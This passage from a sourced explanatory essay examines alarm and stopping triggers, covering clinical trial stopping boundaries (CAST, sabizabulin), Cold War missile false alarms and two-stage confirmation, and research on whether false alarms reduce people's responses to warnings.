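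## What happened when trials reached their stopping boundaries

The investigators in CAST, a trial of heart drugs, wanted to test only for benefit, but the trial crossed its harm boundary in April 1989, when about a sixth of the expected events had been recorded. Other trials have stopped early because a treatment seemed to work, and researchers disagree about how much to trust the size of the benefit those trials reported.

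### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, which are associated with a fourfold higher death rate. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress these beats. As DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, doctors widely believed that the drugs would therefore prevent deaths, although earlier trials had not shown this. According to the University of Washington slides, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) had trouble recruiting because some doctors thought it unethical to give these patients a placebo.

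The investigators planned to enroll 4,400 patients. Each patient first tried the drugs until one suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. The investigators then randomly assigned the patient to continue on that drug or switch to a matching placebo. They chose a one-sided test because proving harm was not their main aim, and they thought a monitoring board was unlikely to let a trial run until harm was proven.

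The board first met in March 1987, three months before the first patient joined. It recommended a stricter test of benefit, which lowered the trial's power from 90% to about 85%. The formula for the benefit and harm boundaries allocated half the false-positive allowance evenly over the course of the trial and the other half to the final analysis. In April 1989 this put the harm boundary at a *z* of 2.97. An O'Brien-Fleming-type formula would have put it at about 5.5, and the trial would not have come close to crossing it.

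The table shows the sudden deaths and cardiac arrests that the board saw at its main looks.

| Look | On active drug | On placebo | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, all three drugs | 19 | 3 | Continue |
| April 1989, all three drugs | 35 | 13 | Stop encainide and flecainide |
| April 1991, first two weeks of moricizine | 12 | 3 | Continue |
| July 1991, first two weeks of moricizine | 15 | 3 | Stop moricizine |

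In September 1988 the board didn't know which group was taking the drugs, because its members had chosen to see the groups under code letters to stay objective. The *z* was 3.43 in the direction of harm, past the boundary of 3.22 that the formula would have set. The members decided to continue the trial regardless of which group was on placebo, because 22 events were only about 5% of the expected total and the trial was meant to test long-term treatment. According to the University of Washington slides, blinding a board is ill-advised because members waste time on what they would do if the results pointed the other way, and their preconceptions have the most influence when they don't know which group is which.

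However, the September count was incomplete. After staff gathered late reports from the clinics, it became 22 against 10, which would not have crossed the boundary. A board that had stopped the trial in September would soon have seen its evidence weaken. But the difference was still worrying, and if the members had known that the extra deaths were among patients on the drugs, they would have had good reason to chase the missing reports at once instead of planning to meet again in six months.

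In late January 1989 the trial's coordinating centre told the sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, that the difference between the groups had grown. The board learned which group was which on 2 March. It asked staff to check that nobody had mixed up the treatment codes and to collect unreported events from every clinic. By its meeting on 16 and 17 April the checks had confirmed the result, and *z* was 3.22, past the boundary of 2.97.

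Encainide and flecainide accounted for the excess deaths. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients taking them and 22 among 725 on placebo, or 7.7% against 3.0%. The board recommended stopping both drugs but kept moricizine, which had few events and a slight trend in its favour. It told the sponsor the same day, and the investigators heard the next day. The public heard soon afterwards, because many people outside the trial were taking the drugs.

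Without a harm boundary, the board could still have stopped the trial on its own judgment, but it would have had no agreed standard of evidence to show doctors who were convinced the drugs saved lives. A one-sided test also gives the same formal result, "no benefit shown", for a harmful drug as for a useless one, and doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs for their effect on the heartbeat.

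A delay would have harmed patients in the trial too. By April 1989 there had been 22 more events on the drugs than on placebo. If later events had split in the same proportion, waiting until half of the expected 300 events had occurred would have added about 47 to that excess. Milder symptoms would have given no warning, because nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common with encainide, flecainide and placebo, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

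For the moricizine trial, the board added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment. Everyone in the original trial had taken an active drug during that period, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths that occurred then. By April 1991, 12 patients had died with moricizine and 3 without it, but the board continued the trial because the result had not crossed the harm boundary. Three months later the count was 15 to 3, the chance of eventually showing a long-term benefit had fallen below 10%, and the board ended the trial.

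CAST was not the only trial to find evidence of harm. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, presents nine such trials, eight of which ended early.

### Whether early stopping exaggerates benefit

Trials that stop early for benefit have often had good luck, so they can overstate the benefit. Suppose a drug works as well as the designers hoped, and the trial has 90% power and one interim look, halfway through, with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. To stop there, the trial must show a benefit at least 22% larger than the true one. About 31% of such trials would stop, and on average they would overstate the benefit by about 50%. On average, the rest would have slightly bad luck in their first half and end up understating the benefit by about 11%.

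*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) looked for this effect in published research by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had addressed the same 63 questions without stopping early. Reviewers who could not see the results decided which trials were similar enough to compare. For each question, the researchers divided the relative risk (the risk of the bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others.

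On average, the relative risk in trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in the other trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If a treatment reduced risk by 20% in the other trials, the stopped trials would typically show a 43% reduction. If it had no effect in the other trials, the stopped trials would typically show a 29% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no statistically significant benefit.

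The largest gaps came from stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events. In those with 500 or more, the ratio was 0.88. About three-quarters of the stopped trials had a formal stopping rule, but after accounting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found no significant difference between trials with and without one.

Several statisticians replied that the comparison was biased. In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor objected that a trial's results determine whether it is grouped with the stopped trials or the completed ones. They likened this to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group after a trial and concluding that the treatment worked. In the example above, the stopped trials report a benefit about 68% larger than the completed trials do, but only 50% larger than the true benefit.

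In the same exchange of letters, Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes argued that averaging all the trials of a treatment removes any meaningful bias. The example supports them, because weighting each trial by its number of patients makes the average estimate equal the true benefit, and leaving out the stopped trials would make it too low. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney found that the stopped trials and comparison trials in the data were poorly matched. The stopped trials of one breast cancer drug had tested it after surgery, while two of the three comparison trials had enrolled patients whose cancer had already spread.

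Bassler's group answered that the ratio was still 0.85 when they compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones. They also suspected that real research departs from the theory, because journals favour positive results and an apparent success discourages further trials. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopped trials tend to overstate benefits, but called the bias modest and easy to correct with existing methods. They conceded that researchers use those methods less often than they should.

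Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with known true effects, so they could compare each trial's result directly with the truth. The typical trial that stopped early had only 72 events and showed a 55% reduction in risk when the true reduction was about 39%. Trials modelled on a large blood-pressure study overstated the reduction by only about 2 percentage points. The treatment was actually harmful in fewer than 1% of the stopped trials. These figures depend on experts' guesses about how often new drugs work, and the exaggeration was greater with more pessimistic guesses.

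In the simulation, raising the boundary from *z* = 2 to *z* = 3 reduced the typical overstatement of the benefit only from 15.7 percentage points to 14.5. Keeping the overstatement below 5 points took about 250 events. The statisticians are right about averages over many trials, but a doctor relying on one small stopped trial should expect the real benefit to be smaller than reported. Designers who want an accurate estimate of the benefit would do better to require a minimum number of events than to raise the boundary.

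### Sabizabulin: a boundary crossed and a drug refused

In 2022 the drug company Veru tested sabizabulin on hospital patients with severe COVID-19. It planned one interim look, after 150 patients, with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, part of an online guide to adaptive trials, reports that Veru cut the trial's planned size from 300 to 210 on 29 March, after enrolling 198 patients. The interim look took place ten days later. The first 150 patients now made up 71% of the planned total instead of 50%, so the p-value needed to stop rose from 0.003 to 0.016 (the *z* boundary fell from about 2.97 to 2.41). The monitoring committee recommended stopping for benefit.

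A change like this doesn't raise the false-positive rate if the people who make it know nothing about the results. But outsiders can't easily check what they knew, and a result between the old and new boundaries would stop the trial only because of the change. Forbidding changes to the planned size shortly before a look would be safer.

In the full results, 78.4% of the 134 patients given sabizabulin were alive after 60 days, compared with 58.6% of the 70 given a placebo. That works out to 29 deaths in each group. The total of 58 is far fewer than the 250 events that Liu and Garrison recommend. The FDA (2022) acknowledged in a briefing document that the trial had met its main goal, but listed several doubts. The death rate on placebo was high. The two groups differed in their other treatments and in how long they had been in hospital before joining. Staff who gave the drug through a feeding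 tube might also have recognised it. The agency thought none of these problems alone invalidated the result, but that together they raised questions about such a small trial.

In November 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted 8 to 5 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Pulmonary-Allergy Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), some of the five who voted in the drug's favour also had doubts, but wanted to give patients at high risk of dying another option while larger trials ran. The FDA declined to authorise the drug in March 2023. A stopping boundary protects only against being misled by chance, and most of the agency's doubts were about other kinds of error.

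### Why committees treat boundaries as guidelines

The CAST board called its harm boundary advisory because its members did not want to be bound by it. DeMets and Friedman explain that a board may reasonably stop a trial before the results reach a harm boundary if other findings also suggest harm. A board also has to weigh the risk to patients in the trial against the need for evidence strong enough to change what doctors do.

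A committee may also continue a trial past a boundary for benefit. The CHARM programme compared candesartan with a placebo in three trials of patients with chronic heart failure. At the fourth interim look, mortality was 24% lower on candesartan, which met the stopping criterion. The trials continued, and the final reduction was 9%. Applied Clinical Trials cites the case to argue that a trial should run to its planned end unless there is "proof beyond a reasonable doubt", and notes that continuing avoided an exaggerated claim.

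If the 24% had been real, continuing the trial would have led to more deaths in the placebo group. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming see serious ethical problems in continuing a trial merely to measure a benefit more precisely once a treatment is clearly better at preserving life. But if long-term evidence matters and waiting is unlikely to cause irreversible harm, they would use very strict stopping boundaries or none.

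This discretion doesn't weaken the protection against approving useless drugs, provided the committee never stops short of the benefit boundary and claims success.

### What made the trigger credible, and what is peculiar to trials

The trigger is credible mainly because designers and monitors agree on the error rates beforehand, and because normally only a small group of outsiders sees the interim results. CAST did not fully meet the second condition, because NHLBI staff saw unblinded results 17 days before the board did. The NHLBI is a public body and had no drug to sell. Early access would be more dangerous with a commercial sponsor, because a company that knew how its trial was going could move the boundary by changing the trial's planned size.

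Other fields can copy these arrangements more easily than the statistics. Trials assign treatment at random, so if a drug is useless, the two groups' results should differ only by random variation. Before the first patient joins, statisticians can calculate how much variation to expect each time they check the results. Nobody can calculate this for a missile-warning system, whose false readings may come from a faulty chip or a research rocket. The placebo group also shows what happens without the treatment, whereas a health agency that closes every school can't observe how the epidemic would have gone with schools open.

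Medicine also has many trials to learn from. Bassler and colleagues compared hundreds of them, and researchers could still dispute how much early stopping distorts the results. There is no comparable record for an event that has happened at most once, so a stated false-positive rate of 2.5% for a trigger tied to such an event would be largely a guess.

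## Requiring a second check before an irreversible response

Nobody has ever fired nuclear missiles at the United States, so its warning crews have no hits or misses to learn from. During the Cold War they also had little time, because a missile from the Soviet Union would have arrived in about half an hour. The US military therefore divided its trigger into stages. A weak signal was enough to start a conference call among duty officers, and sometimes to send bomber crews to their aircraft. Launching weapons would have taken stronger evidence and an order from the president.

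### Three conferences

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described these stages after two false alarms in one week. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, analysed satellite and radar data. It sent the results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, officers at these four posts held up to three kinds of conference.

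| Conference | Who takes part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 147 (78 in 1979, 69 in 1980) |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers too, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

Officers held about seven routine conferences a day, usually because a sensor had picked up something harmless or staff had repositioned one in a way that might cause odd readings. Possible threats came up about twice a week, and roughly one in 37 led to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater call it a continuing problem to keep the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping it with irrelevant reports.

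*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says officers contained the alarm before it reached that level.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only four threat assessment conferences. If every such conference had the same independent chance of escalating, that result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 53%. Hart and Goldwater say that no missile attack conference had ever taken place, but they don't say how many threat assessment conferences there were before 1979. According to a 1977 White House table published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, a medium or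 high assessment from NORAD immediately turned a threat assessment conference into a missile attack conference.

The first stage could be so sensitive because its response was easy to reverse. Defense Secretary Brown explained this to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980). In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept armed bombers in the air. Better warning let it keep them on the ground, but crews then had to start their engines at any sign of missiles, however unlikely. They often practised this anyway, and could simply shut the engines down again.

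Even a reversible step carries a risk if an enemy can see it. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect a US alert and start one of their own. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a US defense official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

### Heat and radar

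The US system used two physical signs to detect a missile. Satellites detected infrared light from the burning rocket motor, and ground radars later tracked the missile itself. Different things cause false alarms in the two kinds of sensor. Sunlight reflected from clouds can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but it doesn't affect a radar. In 1960, echoes from the moon caused a radar in Greenland to report a missile attack, which an infrared satellite would not have confirmed.

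US satellites also had their own second check. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), each satellite scanned the Earth every ten seconds and compared successive images. A missile would usually have moved between images, while most natural bright spots would hardly have moved.

If the two sensors agree, there is a missile, but it may not be an attack. In March 1980 Soviet forces test-fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers convened a threat assessment conference. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that they ended it five minutes later, after working out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski,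 thought the officers had been prudent to hold the conference.

### What a second check does to the two errors

Suppose the first check has false-positive rate *f*₁ and hit rate *h*₁, and the second has *f*₂ and *h*₂. If the checks are independent and the trigger fires only when both are positive, its false-positive rate is *f*₁*f*₂ and its hit rate is *h*₁*h*₂. Both rates are lower than with the first check alone, but the false-positive rate falls by a much larger factor because *f*₂ is much smaller than *h*₂.

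The table applies this to the invented trigger from earlier, which catches 95% of events and fires in 1% of quiet periods. There are 100 events in 100,000 periods, and the second check has the same rates as the first.

| The trigger fires when | False alarms | Hits | Misses | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first check is positive | 999 | 95 | 5 | 91% |
| Either check is positive | 1,988 | 100 | 0 | 95% |
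| Both are positive, with independent errors | 10 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Both are positive, and a tenth of the first check's false alarms also fool the second | 109 | 90 | 10 | 55% |
| Both are positive, and all of the first check's false alarms also fool the second | 999 | 90 | 10 | 92% |

An independent second check is much better than a higher threshold. Raising this trigger's threshold until it gave about 100 false alarms would increase misses to 19, whereas the second check leaves 10 false alarms and 10 misses. The table also supports using different rules for different responses. Bomber crews, who want to miss nothing, can start their engines when either check is positive, but a missile launch should require both.

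A fault shared by both checks removes most of the benefit of the second. If a fraction *c* of the first check's false alarms have a cause that also fools the second, the combined false-positive rate is *f*₁[*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*₂], which can't fall below *cf*₁ however good the second check is. In the fourth row, cutting *f*₂ to a tenth of its value would reduce false alarms only from 109 to 101. Finding and removing the shared cause would help far more.

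Even two good checks may not be enough for an event as rare as a nuclear attack. Suppose one first-stage alarm in 100,000 is a real attack, and a second check never misses an attack but wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. When the second check confirms an alarm, the chance of a real attack is still only about 1%. Confirmation by a third check of the same quality would raise that chance to about 91%, but only if the third check's errors were independent of errors in the other two.

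### What it costs in minutes

Infrared satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile launched from Soviet territory, while the main radars gave about 15. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite's warning therefore used up 10 to 15 minutes, or around half the time available. For a missile from a submarine near the coast, an older radar system gave only three to seven minutes.

Odom described such a case in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have included Brzezinski and Brown, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was already passing. The radar had picked up a spent rocket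 body falling out of orbit. Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

Part of the problem is that officials want to respond before the missiles land. After the June 1980 false alarms, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged Carter's staff to strengthen the command system so that it could survive a large attack. The president could then respond when he chose, instead of within the five or ten minutes that NORAD's warning gave him. He would have time for an extra check, and if he waited until the missiles were due to land, he would know whether they were real.

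### Simulated missiles, November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. Press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. According to the Archive's earlier account, staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

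Officers convened a threat assessment conference. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that crews of land-based nuclear missiles received a preliminary warning and that at least ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, but without the president.

Sensor data stopped the alarm from going further. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Brown's report on the incident to Brzezinski. Some sensor data went straight to SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD's computers, so officers there noticed discrepancies within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack spurious in under six minutes. According to a headline on the Archive's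 later collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, or with the fact that nobody convened a missile attack conference.

Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases of test data entering the live system, on consecutive days four months later. In one, a computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as real. In the other, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position after receiving a wrong instruction. Both times officers held a missile display conference, recognised the error and moved no forces. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. It eventually built a separate test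 centre for $16 million.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any missiles. Within two minutes SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber crews to start their engines, as his instructions required.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, gives the rest of the sequence. After six minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. By then all the command posts believed the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference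 set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

The officers had been convinced the alarm was false because the sensors had detected no missiles, the missile counts followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different counts. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines a second time, although engineers had installed software to catch the error.

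Investigators traced both alarms to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff couldn't see what they were sending. The test message was itself a precaution, and *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar, warns that each added precaution makes a system more complex.

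A well-known story may be about that night. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates's story is usually dated to 9 November 1979, but Forden says that alarm came shortly before 9 a.m., so the hour fits 3 June better, as do the numbers.

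### What changed afterwards

NORAD added software that checked each outgoing message against the original data, and a screen that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving. It also stopped using the attack-warning format to test the lines. This last change seems the most valuable because it helps even if NORAD had blamed the wrong chip. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. The command posts also opened a permanent voice line so officers could quickly tell each other about a false display.

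SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. SAC changed this so that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data arriving directly from the sensors. A NORAD briefing paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (National Security Archive), says SAC would wait to alert crews until either NORAD reported medium or high confidence or direct sensor data arrived.

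This was a good place to add a second check, because the comparison takes little time and would have kept the crews in their barracks on 3 June. Either source can justify an alert, so SAC could still raise one if its link to NORAD broke. But the comparison protects only against faults between the sensors and the display. If a satellite registers sunlight as a missile, SAC and NORAD will receive the same wrong reading.

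### Sunlight over Montana, 1983

That kind of error caused a Soviet false alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported one US missile launch after another, five in all. Forden and colleagues think high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor. The satellite viewed the base at a low angle to reduce such reflections, but that night the sun, the base and the satellite happened to line up.

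Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to validate the satellites' warnings, judged the alarm false and took no action. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The computer may already have passed the warning to the Soviet General Staff, which seems to have been telephoning him for more information.

One satellite had produced all five reports under the same conditions, so they were not independent pieces of evidence. Petrov's own check was independent of the satellite, since he compared its report with what he expected a real attack to look like. But his check was fragile, because it would not have caught a fault like those at NORAD, which falsely showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if sunlight had made the satellite report that many.

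The Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite in a different orbit the following year. Sunlight was much less likely to cause false alarms in both satellites at once, because they viewed the missile fields from very different angles. Both still detected infrared light, so they had more in common than a satellite and a radar would.

### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a four-stage rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its speed and height resembled those of a US Trident missile, and it crossed the path that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that path could have blinded Russia's radars just before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that connected him to his military advisers, which he said he had never done before.

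Russia has never released the official details, but Forden and colleagues think its satellites provided the second check. The satellites were watching the US missile fields and would have shown that no missiles had left them. Russian officers followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert, perhaps because the check could not rule out an attack from the sea. No satellite was watching the parts of the Atlantic and Pacific from which submarines could fire.

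By 2000 most of Russia's early-warning satellites had failed, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the rest could watch the American missile fields for no more than 17 hours a day. If Russia had required both satellite and radar confirmation, it could not have confirmed an attack for at least seven hours a day, and an attacker could have chosen those hours. Dropping the requirement whenever the satellites were out of view would have removed its protection against another false alarm from a research rocket. Anyone who requires a second check should decide in advance what happens when it isn't available.

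### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. The machines had produced false data, people had recognised it, and many further decisions stood between starting engines and launching an attack. Their conclusion is persuasive for those two alarms, because the sensors contradicted the displays throughout and officers knew it within minutes.

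Brown was less comfortable, though he agreed that the safeguards had worked. In November 1979 he had called the system fundamentally sound. After three false alarms in two weeks, one lasting six seconds in May and two in June, he told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that his confidence in the computers had weakened further. He suggested telling the press there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to an irreversible step. Odom wanted outsiders to investigate because he didn't think the Joint Chiefs and SAC should review the problems alone. The GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and it testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

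Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied these incidents, argues that officials relied too heavily on human judgment. If Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false data, or if relations had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* makes a related point about November 1979, when low tension made officers sceptical from the start. In a crisis, they would be more likely to expect an attack and would demand less evidence, so the human check would be weakest when a false alarm was most dangerous. Petrov did doubt his computer at a very tense time, but he is a single counterexample.

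Sagan also thinks defense officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting faults in how they ran the system. The record partly supports him. Test data entered the live system again after Brown had ruled it out, and the software added after 3 June failed on 6 June. Yet the officers caught all these errors before any irreversible step. The senators were judging what happened in June 1980, and a few years of peacetime alarms can't show whether Sagan is right about what could happen in a worse year.

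Officials also worried about missing a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Marshal Shulman, an adviser on Soviet policy, complained in a State Department (1979) memo of complacency about false alerts, which he said were not rare. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers busy tracing stray data could still have recognised a real attack that followed it. Forden writes that many officers took the June 1980 alarm less seriously than the one in November. But the June displays were also much less convincing, so the officers' reaction doesn't show that the first false alarm had made them less responsive.

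## Finding out whether false alarms make people stop responding

A cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people respond less to later alarms. The missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 are poor evidence for it because the 1980 alarm was less convincing in itself, and most other evidence has a similar problem. The right test compares people who receive equally convincing alarms after different histories of false alarms.

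Low compliance alone doesn't prove that false alarms make people stop responding. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) recounts that 40% of residents disobeyed mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, although officials had warned of "certain death". People may also stay because travel is expensive, they fear looters or they think their house is safe.

The idea that false alarms make people stop responding covers three claims that need different evidence, and any one of them could be true without the others. After false alarms, members of the public may comply less often, operators such as nurses and air traffic controllers may respond more slowly or not at all, and officials may become reluctant to fire the trigger.

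Ignoring an alarm can be sensible. If one alarm in ten is true, and responding does a fifth as much harm as it prevents when the alarm is true, people are better off ignoring the alarms. The cry-wolf effect does harm when people ignore alarms that are still worth answering.

### Experiments that control the history

In the laboratory, a researcher can control how many false alarms each person receives. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible. But someone who only half believes a warning may still take cover, so this finding doesn't show that false alarms make people stop responding.

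*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) measured how false alarms affect people's decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes the set-up. The 354 participants, all psychology students, played the role of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Some students received advice on when to salt. In the group with the normal false alarm level, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false (64%). Another group received 56 recommendations, of which 38 were false (68%), and it followed the advice less often and earned less.

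The advice in the second group was still worth following. Salting on all 56 occasions would have cost $56,000, while never salting would have cost $90,000 in penalties. The 11 additional recommendations would have cost $11,000 and avoided $10,000 in penalties, a net loss of only $1,000. The students probably lost money mainly by ignoring good advice.

LeClerc and Joslyn found that slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions. Both very low and very high rates made decisions worse. They considered the effect moderate.

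*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), the largest of these experiments, recruited 2,000 people in Britain to play ten rounds of an online game for real money. In each round participants had 500 points, which they would lose if the coming season was extreme. They saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and said how much they would pay for full protection. One group received accurate forecasts, another too many warnings and a third too few. In the tenth round everyone received an accurate forecast, so the groups differed only in what they had experienced in earlier rounds.

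| Forecasts in the first nine rounds | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many warnings | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too few warnings | 349 points | 202 points |

In the group that received too many warnings, about 58% of warnings were false, compared with 25% in the group with accurate forecasts. The extra false alarms reduced the average offer after a warning by only 8%. A participant who knew the true odds and cared only about average winnings would have reduced it by about 40%. So people learned from false alarms, but they still trusted the warnings much more than the false alarm rate justified.

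The effect was small but lasting. False alarms in the first three rounds reduced the final offer about as much as those in rounds seven to nine. Participants who had experienced many misses also offered 19% more for protection when there was no warning. An owner who raises a threshold so that people keep trusting the alarm may therefore make them less confident that they are safe when it is silent.

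### Deaths and behaviour in tornado warnings

Experiments on students and online volunteers put only a few dollars at stake. The evidence on people whose lives are at risk comes mainly from US tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. They found that where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and its expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

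They also found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, so they concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by raising or lowering its threshold. A lower threshold would catch more tornadoes, but the additional false alarms would cause about as many deaths as the additional warnings prevented.

The study's weakness is that it doesn't measure what people did. Areas with many false alarms may have other features that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model can adjust only for the measured ones. The effect is also surprisingly large given how little people's behaviour changed in the experiments.

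Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people in 17 counties, within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning there, and asked how they had responded. Where a county's false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

The researchers knew of no earlier quantitative study that had linked the false alarm ratio directly to protective behaviour, and they urged caution in interpreting their results. Only 11% of the households in their sample responded. More seriously, everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio, so the study effectively compares only 17 counties. The events ranged from violent tornadoes to warnings without any tornado, and the analysis did not adjust for this. If the more violent tornadoes struck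 counties with fewer false alarms, residents there would have had a better reason to shelter.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a larger set of surveys that found no such effect. The surveys, done in 2016, covered 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states, including many who lived in mobile homes. The false alarm ratio in their counties averaged about 87%, but it did not predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado warning.

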